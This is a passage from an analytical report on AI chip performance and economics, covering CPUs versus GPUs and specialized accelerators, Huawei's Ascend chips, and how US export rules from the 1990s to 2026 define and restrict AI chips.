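| 1 user | 16 GB | 52 | 52 |
| 100 users | 480 GB | 1.8 | 175 |

With 100 times as many users, the Xeon produces only about three times as many tokens. Two B300s could read the same 480 gigabytes in about 30 milliseconds and give each user more than 30 tokens per second. These are upper limits that leave out the stored data for each conversation, but they show why the method suits a private server better than a commercial service.

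Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic needed for training on CPUs and AI chips alike. Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 31 times less than if every token used all the parameters. To finish in 100 days at 40% utilization, a developer would need about 370 B300s or 3,200 Xeons. The B300s would cost $26 million and the Xeons about $44 million, or $111 million at the 16% utilization that LineShine may have achieved. The gap could be larger because the experts would be spread across many machines, and sending tokens between them would heavily load the network.

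### Weights of one or two bits

Another way to help CPUs is to store each weight in fewer bits. In some models, every weight is −1, 0 or 1. A neuron with weights of 1, 0 and −1 and inputs of 1, 2 and 3 needs no multiplication, because its sum is 1 − 3 = −2. Five such weights have 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations, so they fit into one byte, at 1.6 bits each.

CPUs have no circuits for numbers this small, but software can use lookup tables instead. For any two inputs there are only nine possible results, one for each possible pair of weights. The program calculates the nine results once, then looks up the right one for each neuron in the layer.

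Smaller weights also mean less data to read. A 70-billion-parameter model of this kind would fill 14 gigabytes instead of 35 at 4 bits:

| Most tokens per second for one user | 4 bits | 1.6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 24 | 60 |
| B300 | 229 | 571 |

Both chips become 2.5 times as fast, so the gap between them stays at 9.5-fold. The speedup makes more practical difference on small computers. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, has 2 billion parameters, which take up about 0.4 gigabytes at 1.6 bits each. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second from memory could in principle generate 250 tokens per second with it.

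Training gains much less from rounding because it still needs precise weights. Suppose a weight is 0.40, which rounds to 0, and each update adds 0.01. After 11 updates it reaches 0.51 and rounds to 1. If the computer had stored only the rounded value, the weight would have stayed at 0. Developers therefore keep a precise copy of each weight during training and round it only for the calculation. Rounding doesn't reduce the memory needed for that copy or for the averages of past corrections, and the backward pass still uses more precise numbers.

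BitNet b1.58 2B4T is small enough that CPUs could train it. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training its 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, only 1.6 times as much as Fugaku-LLM, which was trained on CPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 130 times as much compute as BitNet, whether its finished weights took up 16 bits each or 1.6.

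Low-bit models could also favour specialised chips in the long run. In Horowitz's figures, removing the multiplication cuts the energy needed for an 8-bit multiplication and addition from 0.23 pJ to 0.03 pJ. A CPU would barely benefit, because overhead takes nearly all its energy, but a chip that spends most of its energy on arithmetic could save much of the total.

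## Do chips more specialized than GPUs widen the gap?

Chips more specialized than GPUs usually widen the gap far less than moving from CPUs to GPUs did. In a September 2026 test, Google's Ironwood TPU produced up to 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 GPU. Some start-ups report gains of tenfold or more, but these are mostly gains in speed for a single user, and their chips work poorly when models change.

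A GPU with matrix units already gets the largest energy saving that specialization offers. In Dally's figures, overhead takes only 16% to 21% of the energy of a matrix instruction, so a chip that removed all of it would save at most about a fifth. That overhead lets a GPU run new kinds of models, physical simulations and graphics. Much larger gains have to come from other parts of the design, mainly memory.

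### TPUs and other cloud companies' chips

The first TPU could only run trained models, but later ones can also train them. The later ones have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and up to 9,216 chips of the seventh generation, Ironwood, can be linked together. TPUs have no graphics circuits and rely on large systolic arrays, which have measured 256 by 256 since the sixth generation.

A large array wastes capacity when a model's matrices don't fit it. Attention works in parallel parts called heads, and each head in Llama 3 8B represents a token with 128 numbers. On a 256-wide array, half the circuits multiply by zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 64 numbers per head, so three-quarters of the circuits are wasted. GPUs work on smaller blocks and waste almost no capacity in either case.

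Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, published the first outside test of Ironwood. They ran Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, at 8 bits:

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Total tokens per second per chip, at 20 for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |

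The 50% advantage over the B200 comes from the second row, where Ironwood was only 5% faster, so nearly all of it reflects a lower estimated cost per hour. Part of that cost difference may come from Nvidia's profit margin rather than a better design. At most other speeds, Ironwood was slower than the Nvidia chips but still cheaper per token.

The test also kept Nvidia's GPUs at 8-bit precision. Ironwood has no 4-bit circuits, and Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's GPUs stay ahead when they use their 4-bit circuits, with some loss of quality. A GB300 rack that used separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers was also about 30% more cost-effective than Ironwood at medium response times.

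Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning their software for this model. Tuning it for a new model takes weeks if the model's matrices suit the array. If they fit badly, engineers first have to write new low-level code just to match a GPU.

Google has since specialized further, with one chip for training (TPU 8t) and another for inference (TPU 8i). Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims that the inference chip delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. According to StorageReview, 9,600 of the training chips together reach 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 4 bits. Each chip therefore reaches 12.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a third of Rubin's speed, so Google is not trying to build the fastest individual chip.

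Amazon and Meta also design their own chips. Reuther and colleagues describe Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium as multi-core tensor chips, and Meta's MTIA as an 8-by-8 grid of processing elements, each with two small programmable cores. A company that runs the same few services at large scale can accept a more specialized chip more easily than a company that sells chips to many kinds of customers.

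### Keeping the model on the chip

Cerebras and Groq keep a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory that sits among a chip's arithmetic circuits, instead of in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, while Groq uses many small chips. Groq also leaves out the caches and much of the control logic because its software plans every step in advance.

SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space:

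| | Memory for weights | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 4 |
| Groq | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 576 |

Cerebras's wafer has more than 6,000 times the H100's bandwidth, but bandwidth isn't the only limit on how fast it generates text. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it was 4.4 times as fast per token as the H100 when running the small Llama 3.1 8B for very few users. Groq was 3.3 times as fast, and SambaNova, whose chip is a grid of reconfigurable units, was 2.1 times as fast.

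### How the best platform changes with the work

Golden and colleagues compared eight platforms: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, Google's TPU v5e and Intel's Gaudi. They measured speed and power on real hardware where they could, but tested the speed of Groq and SambaNova's newest chip through online services. Their Cerebras and Groq machines didn't let them vary the batch size, so they calculated the effects of batch size, text length and model size from the chips' specifications.

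They counted a platform as one of the best if no other was both faster and more energy-efficient:

| Model and load | Best platforms |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, long text, small batches | Cerebras |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long text, large batches | SambaNova, MI300X, H100 and TPU |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one user | Cerebras, H100 and MI300X |

"Long text" here means 128,000 tokens. At that length, the stored data for one conversation with Llama 3.1 70B takes about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits, which nearly fills the SRAM on one wafer. A batch of 100 users would need about 100 wafers, so the advantage of SRAM disappears quickly as batches grow. With shorter texts, Cerebras can serve larger batches before the others catch up.

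Groq ranked among the best for the 70-billion-parameter model only when Golden and colleagues left out the time its hundreds of chips spend exchanging data. In tests of single operations, it multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as the H100. But it used up to 19 times as much power as the other platforms, so the extra speed may not have saved energy.

The specialized chips also used more power when idle. The last column below assumes that a chip draws its rated power when busy:

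| | Idle power as a share of rated power | Energy per token at 25% load, compared with full load |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 and MI300X | 20% | 1.6 times |
| Gaudi | 30% | 1.9 times |
| SambaNova | 40% | 2.2 times |
| Cerebras | 80% | 3.4 times |

The study's figure of "10–60% higher idle power" is in percentage points of rated power. The Cerebras system had to be busy about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. A popular service could easily keep it that busy, but a company with a private server might not.

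Golden and colleagues also report that moving a byte across the Cerebras wafer took 34,000 times less energy than sending it between H100s. That figure deserves little weight because their published formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them.

Software was the greatest practical weakness. Preparing a model for Groq's chips could take more than an hour, and getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half. In the end, the only versions that worked were those Groq's engineers had prepared by hand. A buyer who wants to try each new model would lose far more from these delays than from a GPU's higher energy use.

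The study doesn't include Blackwell or Rubin GPUs, and its Gaudi chip is the first of three generations so far. The study is therefore better evidence of how these designs differ than of which company leads today.

### Chips for one architecture or one model

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, an even more specialized chip that runs only transformers. Etched said that a server with eight Sohus could replace 160 H100s, a twentyfold gain per chip. Removing instruction overhead cannot explain a gain that large, so most of it would have to come from fitting more arithmetic circuits on the chip and keeping them busier.

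Such a chip is at risk if model architectures change. Qwen3.5, the model in the Ironwood test, replaces attention in some layers with a calculation that keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it after each token. Google's engineers wrote new software to run those layers on a TPU. New software may not be enough to run them on a chip whose circuits support only standard attention.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a single model into each chip. In its HC1, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are part of the chip's wiring. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company's founder saying that one transistor can store a 4-bit weight and do its multiplication. The chip doesn't fetch weights from separate memory, a step that uses almost all the energy when a GPU generates text for one user.

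In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims that Taalas's HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user, costs a twentieth as much to build as existing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. According to Notebookcheck, Taalas measured a B200 at 353 tokens per second on the same model, which makes the HC1 48 times as fast. CNX Software (2026) also reports a speed close to 17,000, but Taalas ran the tests itself, and The Next Platform was still waiting for independent tests when the company presented the chip in February 2026.

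But a GPU serving one user is mostly idle. The table compares the HC1 with a B300, which has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. It uses Taalas's own figures for the HC1, and assumes 16-bit numbers on the B300 and an average of 1,500 tokens per conversation, which take up about 0.2 gigabytes per user:

| | HC1 | B300 with 1 user | B300 with 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read per step | | 16 GB | 213 GB |
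| Tokens per second for each user | 17,000 | at most 500 | at most 38 |
| Total tokens per second | 17,000 | at most 500 | at most 38,000 |
| Power, including a share of the server | 250 W | 1,900 W | 1,900 W |
| Tokens per joule | 68 | 0.26 | 20 |

The HC1 is about 260 times as energy-efficient as the GPU serving one user and about three times as efficient as the GPU serving 1,000. These ratios use upper limits for the GPU's efficiency, which a real GPU would fall short of, although smaller number formats would raise them. The HC1 already benefits from such formats. It stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges lowers the quality of its answers.

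The HC1 can't train models, and an owner can adjust its model only slightly, with small add-on weights. To make chips for a new model, Taalas changes two of the metal layers and has working cards about two months after it receives the weights. Owners who want the new model have to replace their old chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion parameters per chip, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would still need 50 chips.

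Larger companies are combining these designs with GPUs. Nvidia struck a $20 billion deal for Groq, and AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs. AMD is also working with Cerebras on systems that combine the wafer's fast responses with the high total output of GPU racks.

### Can better design make up for older manufacturing?

The HC1 is made on a 6 nm process, which is older than the one Nvidia uses for the B200. If design can generally make up for older manufacturing, denying a country access to advanced chip factories achieves less.

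*Defying Moore* makes the general case with Galileo, a 12 nm chip that exists only as a computer model. Galileo has many small cores with simple control logic and caches that send data to the cores before they ask for it. Two versions compete with Nvidia's chips on six neural networks from MLPerf:

| | Small Galileo compared with A100 (7 nm) | Large Galileo compared with H100 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|
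| Inference speed | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Training speed | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Energy efficiency in inference | 7 times | 3.8 times |
| Energy efficiency in training | 6 times | 3 times |

The small version has about the same peak speed as the A100, so its lead comes from keeping its circuits busier. That is plausible, because GPUs often run far below their peak. But the comparison is between a simulated chip and working ones, and new designs often lose performance to software problems that a simulation leaves out.

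Galileo's lead over the H100 is less secure. The comparison uses a 350-watt version of the H100 with a 16-bit peak of 756 trillion operations per second, while the fastest version reaches 989 trillion. Even the slower version beat Galileo at training BERT, the only language transformer in the test, by using 8-bit numbers. Galileo could adopt the same format. However, BERT has only about 340 million parameters and the tests cover a single machine, so the results are weak evidence of how the chips would compare when training a model 200 times larger on thousands of chips. The large Galileo also has 32 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so a large model would have to be split among more chips.

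*Defying Moore* also estimates that moving the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm would make language models at most 2.9 times faster. It uses a version of Amdahl's law in which arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster but memory doesn't improve. If arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory 35% and other delays 1%, the speedup is about 2.5 times. If arithmetic took 90% and memory 10%, the speedup would be 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/14.5), or 6.2 times. Newer manufacturing therefore matters more for training, where arithmetic usually takes most of the time, than for generating answers for a few users at a time.

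Even if Galileo worked as promised, Nvidia could build a similar design at 3 nm and regain its lead. A better design can let a restricted country do more with old factories, but it closes the gap only if competitors don't copy it.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei is the best real-world test, because export controls have cut it off from TSMC's factories and from the machines needed for the newest manufacturing processes. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 at 7 nm in 2019. After losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei redesigned the chip for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, also at 7 nm.

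The resulting chip, the Ascend 910B, raised the official 16-bit peak from 320 to 400 trillion operations per second. CSET found that a quarter of this increase came from counting operations that Huawei had previously left out. Counted consistently, the peak rose from 340 to 400, or 18%. Nvidia roughly tripled its peak between the A100 and the H100, with better manufacturing as well as a new design. The 910B had only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in its predecessor, probably because SMIC produced too many faulty circuits or had too little capacity.

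Huawei's newest chip is the Ascend 950. The table shows the 950DT, the version with faster memory, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and the Ascend figures come from Lockwood and Epoch AI:

| | Ascend 950DT | H100 (2022) | B300 | B300 relative to Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 2,000 | | 13,500 | 6.8 times |
| 8-bit speed | 1,034 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4.4 times |
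| 16-bit speed | 547 | 989 | 2,250 | 4.1 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |

At 8 and 16 bits, Huawei's 2026 chip has little more than half the speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300, which would give Nvidia 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. If the B300 costs $70,000, as estimated earlier, Nvidia would have about twice as much. The Ascend would match or beat the B300 in bandwidth per dollar.

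Manufacturing affects the size of the chip as well as the density of its transistors. The Ascend 950 has two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous chip, the 910C. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that makes 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips without defects would do so for only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips. The same calculation gives 18% at 665 square millimetres and 35% at 400, so the smaller size produces more than three times as many good pieces per wafer. It also leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. At 16 bits, the 950DT is slower than the 910C, which reaches 800 trillion operations per second according to Tom's Hardware.

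The 910C is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. Reuther and colleagues name SMIC as its manufacturer, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC silicon and Korean memory inside.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, compared with 72 GPUs in one Nvidia rack. The 384 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 307 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly twice that of 72 B300s. SemiAnalysis judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in systems of this kind. Huawei's chips are harder to use, though. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

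Connecting more chips also requires making more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 0.88 million H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's production more than the process node does. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

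Huawei plans to start stacking layers of arithmetic circuits in its AI chips in 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that stacking made this year's phone chip 54% denser and cut its power use by 41%. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028 with much smaller transistors, so Huawei's chips may again improve without catching up with Nvidia's.

A chip like the HC1 could help China more, because it needs neither HBM nor the newest process. SMIC can already make chips of roughly that generation, although many chips as large as the HC1, which measures 815 square millimetres, would be defective. Such chips could run Chinese models for many users, but Huawei would still need conventional AI chips to train those models.

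## How do export rules separate AI chips from ordinary processors?

US export rules separate AI chips from ordinary processors by their peak speed, adjusted for the number format, and by whether their makers aim them at data centres. CPUs have no general exemption. Intel's Xeon 6980P reaches the thresholds for data-centre chips because it has matrix units, while AMD's EPYC 9965 has none and stays well below them.

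American officials had drawn a similar line once before. In the 1990s they used speed limits to control supercomputers, until ordinary processors caught up.

### How desktop computers overtook the supercomputer limits

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept powerful computers from communist countries because such machines helped design nuclear weapons and break codes. From 1984 the United States and Japan coordinated their supercomputer exports, at first by naming the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second. Like the peak speeds in today's rules, MTOPS measured a theoretical maximum.

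McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limit rose after it entered American regulations:

| Year | Speed above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 on are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year.

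Mass-market chips forced most of these increases. In 1999 a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III reached about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. A small business could buy a server with several such chips that qualified as a "supercomputer". John Podesta, President Clinton's chief of staff, said the government wanted rules that recognized the "practical impossibility" of controlling microprocessors that sold in the hundreds of thousands every month.

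Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users, crossed one of the limits, 2,000 MTOPS, in 1999. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* recounts how the company used this in its advertising. Above that limit, sales to military buyers in countries such as China needed a licence, and exporters had to give the government ten days' notice before selling to anyone else there, so "ban" was an exaggeration for most customers. In January 2000 the government raised the limit to 6,500 MTOPS, and these requirements no longer applied to the G4.

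By 2002 officials were setting the limit to match products already on the market. One of Intel's Itanium chips had a rating of 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them had a rating of 190,000 MTOPS, the same as the new limit. In 2003 the government dropped most controls on general-purpose microprocessors sold separately. Exporters still needed licences to send fast ones to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, or to military users in countries such as China and Russia.

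### What makes a computer controllable?

The best account of why the limits kept failing is *Building on the Basics*, a study that the US Commerce and Defense departments commissioned. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that speed limits make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and the computers can be controlled.

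By "controllable" they meant that governments and sellers could regulate a computer's export and use at "some tolerable cost in time, effort, and money". It was a matter of degree, and it depended on six features:

| Feature | What makes control harder |
|---|---|
| Size | The computer is small and needs no special room or cooling |
| Age | Owners start reselling it after two or three years |
| Upgrades | Buyers can add processors without the maker's help |
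| Number sold | Tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units |
| Sales channels | Dealers stand between the maker and the user |
| Price | A basic version costs less than about $500,000, within reach of many university departments |

A sensible speed limit has to lie between the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer and the lowest speed that a dangerous application needs. A limit below that range would burden companies without stopping anyone. If the fastest uncontrollable computer is faster than a dangerous application needs, no limit can work for that application.

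In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one group of military research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield applications starting at about 10,000, which left a little room to set a limit between the lower bound and these applications. But they assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after its release, so they expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before 2000. No limit would then work for the least demanding applications in either group.

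Goodman and colleagues also had to decide how to treat clusters of ordinary workstations, since anyone could buy the parts and a cluster could match a supercomputer on some problems. But the links between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so clusters did badly at work that needed constant exchange, and Goodman and colleagues didn't let them set the lower bound for export controls. Gaming cards raise the same problem today, because anyone can buy them and they can match AI chips on some tasks.

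*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, criticised the study for not calculating what control would cost and for setting vague thresholds for the six features. It also found that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. These were fair criticisms of the evidence, but events soon supported the study. In July 1999 the White House Office of the Press Secretary announced that American companies planned to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. It also reported that national security agencies could find no definite speed at which computers became useful to the military.

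Data-centre AI chips would do poorly on several of the six features. They are small, they work in groups of any size, and Nvidia alone makes millions of them a year. They differ from 1990s workstations because very few companies can make them and a frontier developer needs thousands of them in one place.

### The 2022 rule and how Nvidia adapted to it

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, returned to speed limits for chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

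- its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions

Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions. Its 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

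The second condition, on link speed, was included because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data. But a maker could avoid the rule by slowing the links between chips without slowing their arithmetic. Nvidia did this twice for Chinese customers. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. The H800 kept the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic, which was more than three times the limit. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent it from training a very capable model.

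### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced these conditions with simpler ones, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The new rule dropped the test of links and relied on two numbers:

total processing performance (TPP) = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

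Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, which makes formats comparable. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP applies. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and speedups from sparsity don't count. The die area used to calculate performance density includes only silicon with three-dimensional transistors, which roughly means 16 nm and below.

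For chips aimed at data centres, the limits are:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | upper |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lower |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | lower |

BIS normally refuses licences to export upper-category chips to China. The rule created a lighter procedure for lower-category chips, in which exporters notify BIS in advance and BIS tells them whether the sale may go ahead.

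The performance density limit stops a maker from escaping the TPP limit by cutting a large chip into small ones. Suppose Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal pieces and sold them separately. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but it would also have only a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres, so its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92. To sell a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 outside both categories, a maker would have to spread its circuits over more than 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times the area of an H100, which would make the chip very expensive for its speed.

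### An H100, a gaming card and two CPUs

The table applies the formulas to the chips from the earlier comparisons, using the peak speeds already calculated for the CPUs.

| | Calculation | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 8.9 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P at 2.0 GHz | 262 × 16 | about 4,200 | about 1.8 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P at 3.2 GHz | 419 × 16 | about 6,700 | about 2.9 |
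| AMD EPYC 9965 at 2.25 GHz | 28 × 32 | about 900 | not needed |

The H100 is at more than three times the upper limit. The EPYC is far below the lowest threshold of 1,600, and it would stay below even at its maximum clock speed.

The Xeon's density is based on an assumed total area of about 2,300 square millimetres for its several pieces of silicon. The chip falls into the lower category at its base clock of 2.0 GHz, but at its maximum of 3.2 GHz its TPP passes 4,800, which puts it in the upper one. TPP is defined using the highest speed that is theoretically possible, which suggests that the upper category applies even if the chip can't sustain that speed. In either case, the law treats this CPU as an advanced AI chip, which agrees with CSET's finding that the controls covered some CPUs.

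Matrix units explain the difference between the two CPUs. Without them, the Xeon would have only its vector units, which would give it a TPP of about 800 at its maximum clock speed. The rule classifies processors by the circuits they contain, regardless of what their makers call them. This is sensible because matrix units account for most of an AI chip's advantage in arithmetic. It also means that Intel can move a server processor into a controlled category by improving it for AI, and something similar happened to workstation makers in the 1990s.

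### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The RTX 5090 is over the 4,800 limit too, but the rule is less strict for chips that are not "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. Such chips fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. If their TPP is 4,800 or above, exporters still need permission but can use the lighter procedure.

This explains why Nvidia sells special gaming cards in China. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285. Nvidia switched off some of its circuits to make the RTX 4090D, which has a TPP of 4,707. For the later RTX 5090D, Nvidia kept all of the RTX 5090's cores but restricted their speed at AI work, which lowered the TPP to 4,750. The RTX 5090D's density is about 6.3, so an identical chip for data centres would fall in the upper category.

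The test spares BIS from regulating millions of gaming computers. Its weakness is that it relies on the maker's intent, even though the danger comes from how buyers use the chips. A buyer can put a thousand RTX 5090Ds in a warehouse without changing their legal category. Nvidia's GeForce licence prohibits most data-centre use, which strengthens the company's case that the cards are for gamers, but it doesn't physically prevent buyers from using them in data centres.

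The test is also hard to apply earlier in the supply chain, because a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know how a customer will market them, and a customer can lie. TSMC's silicon ended up in Huawei's 910C, for example. BIS therefore requires factories and chip-packaging companies to presume that advanced chips from a designer without approved or authorized status belong in the upper category and are for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has now narrowed the ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

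### The H20 and the limits of peak speed

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a version of the H100 with most of its arithmetic speed removed. The H20's 16-bit peak is 148 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both are just under the relevant thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

Nvidia left the memory alone, and even improved it:

| | H20 | H100 | H100 relative to H20 |
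|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 6.7 times |
| 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 times |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 0.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 0.8 times |

The H20 is poor for training, but it generates text for a single user faster than an H100. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to generate each token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so its limit for one user is 4,000 / 70, or about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 48 on the H100.

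The result changes with the number of users. The roofline model gives the following upper limits for this model on one chip, leaving out each user's stored data:

| Users in the batch | H20 (total tokens per second) | H100 (total tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 30 | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The H20's total output stops rising at about 37 simultaneous users, when its arithmetic circuits are fully busy, compared with about 295 for the H100. Long conversations favor the H20, because the data stored for each one adds to the memory reads and limits how many users fit on a chip. Long prompts put it at a disadvantage, since reading 10,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 12 seconds on an H20 at 40% utilization and less than 2 on an H100.

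The table suggests that TPP greatly understates the H20's performance for small batches and long conversations, but is about right for large batches and for training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes inference as usually limited by memory bandwidth. That would make TPP the wrong measure for much of the work AI chips do, which is a broader conclusion than the table suggests.

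Critics had found the same fault in MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a 2000 report in which the GAO objected that the measure left out memory retrieval times and the connections between processors. Goodman and colleagues had also warned that processing power didn't capture what many military applications needed.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The published thresholds did not change. A few months later the government announced that it would approve sales. China then banned imports of the chip, which IFP interprets as a way of promoting domestic alternatives.

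### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on selling finished chips to China and added memory bandwidth to the published conditions. The rule took effect on 15 January. BIS now decides licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

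| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | no |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | no |

The rule gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the MI325X is just under the TPP ceiling.

The limit on memory bandwidth is looser than the limit on total processing performance (TPP). A chip at both limits would have 81% of the B300's bandwidth but only 39% of its TPP. China could therefore buy chips that come much closer to the B300 at generating answers than at training models.

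The definition of bandwidth is broad, probably to prevent another chip like the H20. It covers both HBM and the cheaper memory on gaming cards. A chipmaker cannot leave memory traffic out of the figure by sending it over the links between chips, because traffic that doesn't count as interconnect must count as memory. The exporter must also report the interconnect speed, though the rule doesn't limit it.

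A chip below the ceilings still faces many conditions:

- The exporter has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their own orders.
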